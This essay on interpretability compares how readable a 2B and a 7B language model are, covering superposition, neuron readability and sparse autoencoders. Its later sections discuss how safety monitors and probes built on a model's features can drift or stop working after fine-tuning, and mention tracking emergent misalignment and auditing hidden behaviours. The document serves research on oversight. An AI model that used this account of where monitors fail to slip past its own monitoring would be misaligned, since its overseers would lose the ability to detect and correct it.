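Behavioural tests cannot always show whether a model has lost a piece of knowledge or a bad habit, or merely stopped displaying it. Interpretability researchers try to find out by studying what the model's internal parts do. No published study appears to have compared how well this works on a matched pair, so any conclusion about the example 7B and 2B models must be inferred from models that also differ in other ways. The evidence suggests that the 2B model would have fewer parts to examine, but that tools built for it might need refitting more often after fine-tuning.

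### What could make a model easier to interpret

Most language models are stacks of layers that share a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as whether the text is in French.

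A model might be easier to interpret because it has fewer parts, because each part has a single meaning, because its circuits (the connected parts that carry out a task) are small, or because a separate tool can recover its features reliably. These properties can conflict, since a model with half as many neurons is no easier to interpret if each neuron has twice as many meanings.

The most common tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a long dictionary of features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives the usual quantity that it minimises:

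‖x − x̂‖² + α × Σ|cᵢ|

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, cᵢ is the strength of feature i, and α sets the penalty for using many features at once.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features and trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Their measures of feature quality generally improved as the autoencoder grew. Comparing two models through their autoencoders therefore partly means comparing the autoencoders, and the 7B model might need a larger one to get features of equal quality.

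### The crowding argument

The main reason to expect the small model to be harder to interpret is that it has fewer dimensions. If it represents as many features as the large model, it has to pack them more tightly. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, at 120 degrees to the other two: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the model multiplies each of its two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

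| Active features | Stored pair | A reads as | B reads as | C reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when only one feature is active. When two are active, each appears at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely occur together, which is true of most features of language. It also makes single dimensions hard to interpret, since the first number in the pair depends on all three features.

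Clean features would not remove the problem entirely. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features still have to interact through the narrow residual stream. Two features that never occur together can therefore appear strongly connected, which misleads anyone trying to read the circuit from the weights.

In the example pair, the 7B model has only modestly more room for features than the 2B model. If the two models have the same proportions, the number of parameters grows with the cube of the width, so the 7B model is about 1.5 times as wide. The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m. By this estimate, the same features would interfere with each other about 1.5 times as much in the 2B model.

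### Must the small model hold as many features?

Two models with equal loss may represent different numbers of features. The 7B model probably stores somewhat more rare facts, and the 2B model may leave out some of the rarest features rather than pack them in. But the 2B model has trained on ten times as much text, which gives it more to learn.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model can represent features when it has too few dimensions for all of them. In weak superposition, it represents only the most common features, and does so cleanly. In strong superposition, it represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In the paper's simplified model, strong superposition makes the loss fall roughly in inverse proportion to width.

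Real language models come close to this pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a measured exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where exact inverse proportion would be 1. The refitted loss formula also fits the pattern. The part of the loss due to size is 0.28 for the 2B model and 0.18 for the 7B model, a ratio of about 1.55, which is close to the estimated ratio of their widths.

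If interference causes that part of the loss, the small model is more crowded despite the equal losses, and makes up for it by learning more during its longer training. But the review cautions that the measurements concern the model's final step, which converts its internal state into token scores, and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The review treats the effect of training time as a separate theory.

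Crowding also depends on how much of its capacity a model uses. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) says the need for compression disappears if a network is big enough or "just doesn't learn that many circuits for training reasons". That could describe a large undertrained model well. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where it would create too much noise. If that is right, crowding would make the 2B model's residual stream harder to read but leave its neurons fairly easy to read.

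A more basic objection is that features may not correspond to directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. In the three-feature example, by contrast, making A stronger only gives more of A. Hewitt's result doesn't rule out superposition, but it means that counting directions per dimension is an incomplete measure of how tangled a model is.

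### Are single neurons readable?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, and about 7% had two related ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

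Cammarata also retrained the image model InceptionV1 in versions that differed up to 300-fold in size, and all of them were broadly readable. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car. These neurons did not combine unrelated things to save space.

This is the most direct evidence against the crowding argument, although it comes from image models and the small versions did not have to match the large ones in capability. A small language model that equals a larger one may have less freedom to use broad concepts. In the same experiments, changing the architecture but not the size or training data raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost zero to at least 99%. A difference in architecture between two models could therefore easily outweigh the effects of size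 and training length.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. In their work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responded to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It made the model more likely to write "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone make it seem to represent unrelated concepts.

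A neuron can thus have several uses overall and still be readable in each context. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. The neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so the circuit is long but intelligible.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Given a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model's output.

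Some researchers do not accept the new view. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

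The language models in these studies were all trained far beyond the compute-optimal ratio. Qwen3-32B was trained on about 1,100 tokens per parameter and Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,900. Neurons can evidently be fairly readable even after long training, but nobody has run the same tests on an undertrained model to see whether its neurons are more readable.

### Fewer neurons in smaller models

A model that uses more neurons at once takes longer to explain, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's experts, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token under the same limit on the rise in loss.

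The larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The last column of the table gives estimates for the 3.5-fold difference in size between the 2B and 7B models, assuming that each family follows a smooth power law.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Implied rise from 2B to 7B |
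|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 2.0 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

On this measure the 2B model would be easier to interpret, because researchers would have roughly half as many active neurons to explain. But the larger models in each family are also more capable. Each Qwen3 model was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 60,000 to 2,600 as size increases. If a model needs more neurons because it is more capable, the difference within a matched pair would shrink or disappear.

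The same work suggests caution about the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert untouched and kept 7.8% of the neurons in the others. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Keeping 12% would have been enough if all the neurons had been ranked together.

Circuits for a specific task can be far smaller than these totals. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. It also found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. A general count of active neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to trace one behaviour, such as a refusal.

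### What changes during a long training run

A model's features keep changing as it trains, and researchers now have several ways to follow them. The simplest is to train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) did this at six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240, using 32,768 features per autoencoder. Features at the last checkpoint were still coherent, including one for definitions and another for the smell, colour or state of a substance.

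Separate autoencoders produce separate dictionaries, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids this by training one dictionary on several checkpoints. Each feature has a strength at each checkpoint. If a feature has strength 1 at an early checkpoint and 3 at a later one, the later checkpoint has three quarters of the total strength. A share near one half indicates that both checkpoints have the feature.

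*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a similar idea to the part of Pythia-160M that converts its internal state into token scores. A dictionary fitted only to the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. Dictionaries fitted separately to 32 checkpoints described each one, but needed many more active features. A single dictionary covering the whole run worked both early and late, though it required extra parameters for each checkpoint.

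These studies show that features change, but not whether they become more or less mixed when training continues far past the compute-optimal point. Cammarata observed that, over training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If neurons keep picking up related patterns like this, those in the overtrained 2B model might respond to a wider range of related things than those in the 7B model. The Olmicro checkpoints would allow a direct test.

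### Do the tools survive fine-tuning?

Developers often build interpretability tools for one version of a model and then release or update another. To test how well sparse autoencoders still work after such a change, Chopra took the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, for which Google had published autoencoders, and fine-tuned four copies, each on a different task. Chopra then ran the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

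| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Raw activations, layer 7 | Autoencoder features, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | Autoencoder features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical relations) | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusals) | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

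The raw activations look almost unchanged, but the features read by the old autoencoder shifted a great deal, especially in the late layer. These results can be consistent, because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 can still differ by 28% of that length. These autoencoders also have thresholds, so a small change in input can turn a feature off. If a feature switches on at 0.50 and fine-tuning lowers its input from 0.52 to 0.48, the autoencoder no longer detects the feature.

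Chopra interprets the shift as a real change in what the model represents. It could also mean that the old dictionary no longer describes the model properly. We can't tell from the similarity scores which explanation is right, and only the second would require a new autoencoder.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a more drastic failure in CLIP, a model that links images and text. The original dictionary "effectively collapses" on a fine-tuned version. Penalising changes to the model's representations kept their overall geometry almost identical, but the overlap in features was still only 0.67, so a developer needs to check the features directly.

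*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), however, reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of autoencoder features in the layer it examined. A safety monitor that relies on other features may therefore keep working after this fine-tuning.

Neurons have a practical advantage here because they need no separate dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and found that fine-tuning reused functions learned in pretraining. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Using neurons to detect harmful text also worked better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

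Such classifiers, called probes when they read a model's activations, are easy to refit with labelled examples. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to use the drift as a warning. One version freezes an autoencoder trained on the base model, tracks the average activation on 115 neutral prompts, and uses the change to predict misalignment. But each model needs its own predictor, calibrated on 100 to 160 checkpoints, so the method reduces the work of refitting but does not eliminate it.

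### Refitting in a matched pair

No study has measured how often probes or autoencoders need refitting as pretraining gets longer. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* provides the nearest evidence, reporting that SmolLM3's features drifted more in fine-tuning once its learning rate had decayed. If the 2B model is sharper after its longer training and decay, its probes and autoencoders would probably need refitting sooner when both models are fine-tuned with the same learning rate. A smaller learning rate for the 2B model could remove much of the difference.

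Weight decay might add to the difference between the two kinds of model. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that stronger weight decay made representations easier to separate linearly, which simple probes depend on. Developers who tune for pretraining loss tend to choose weaker weight decay for overtrained models.

Researchers could test this without fully understanding either model. They could train the same kind of probe on each model to detect harmful requests, fine-tune both models until they have learned a new task equally well, and measure how much accuracy each probe loses.

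Who does the refitting may matter more than how often it is needed, because few people who download and fine-tune the 2B model are likely to run a monitor at all.
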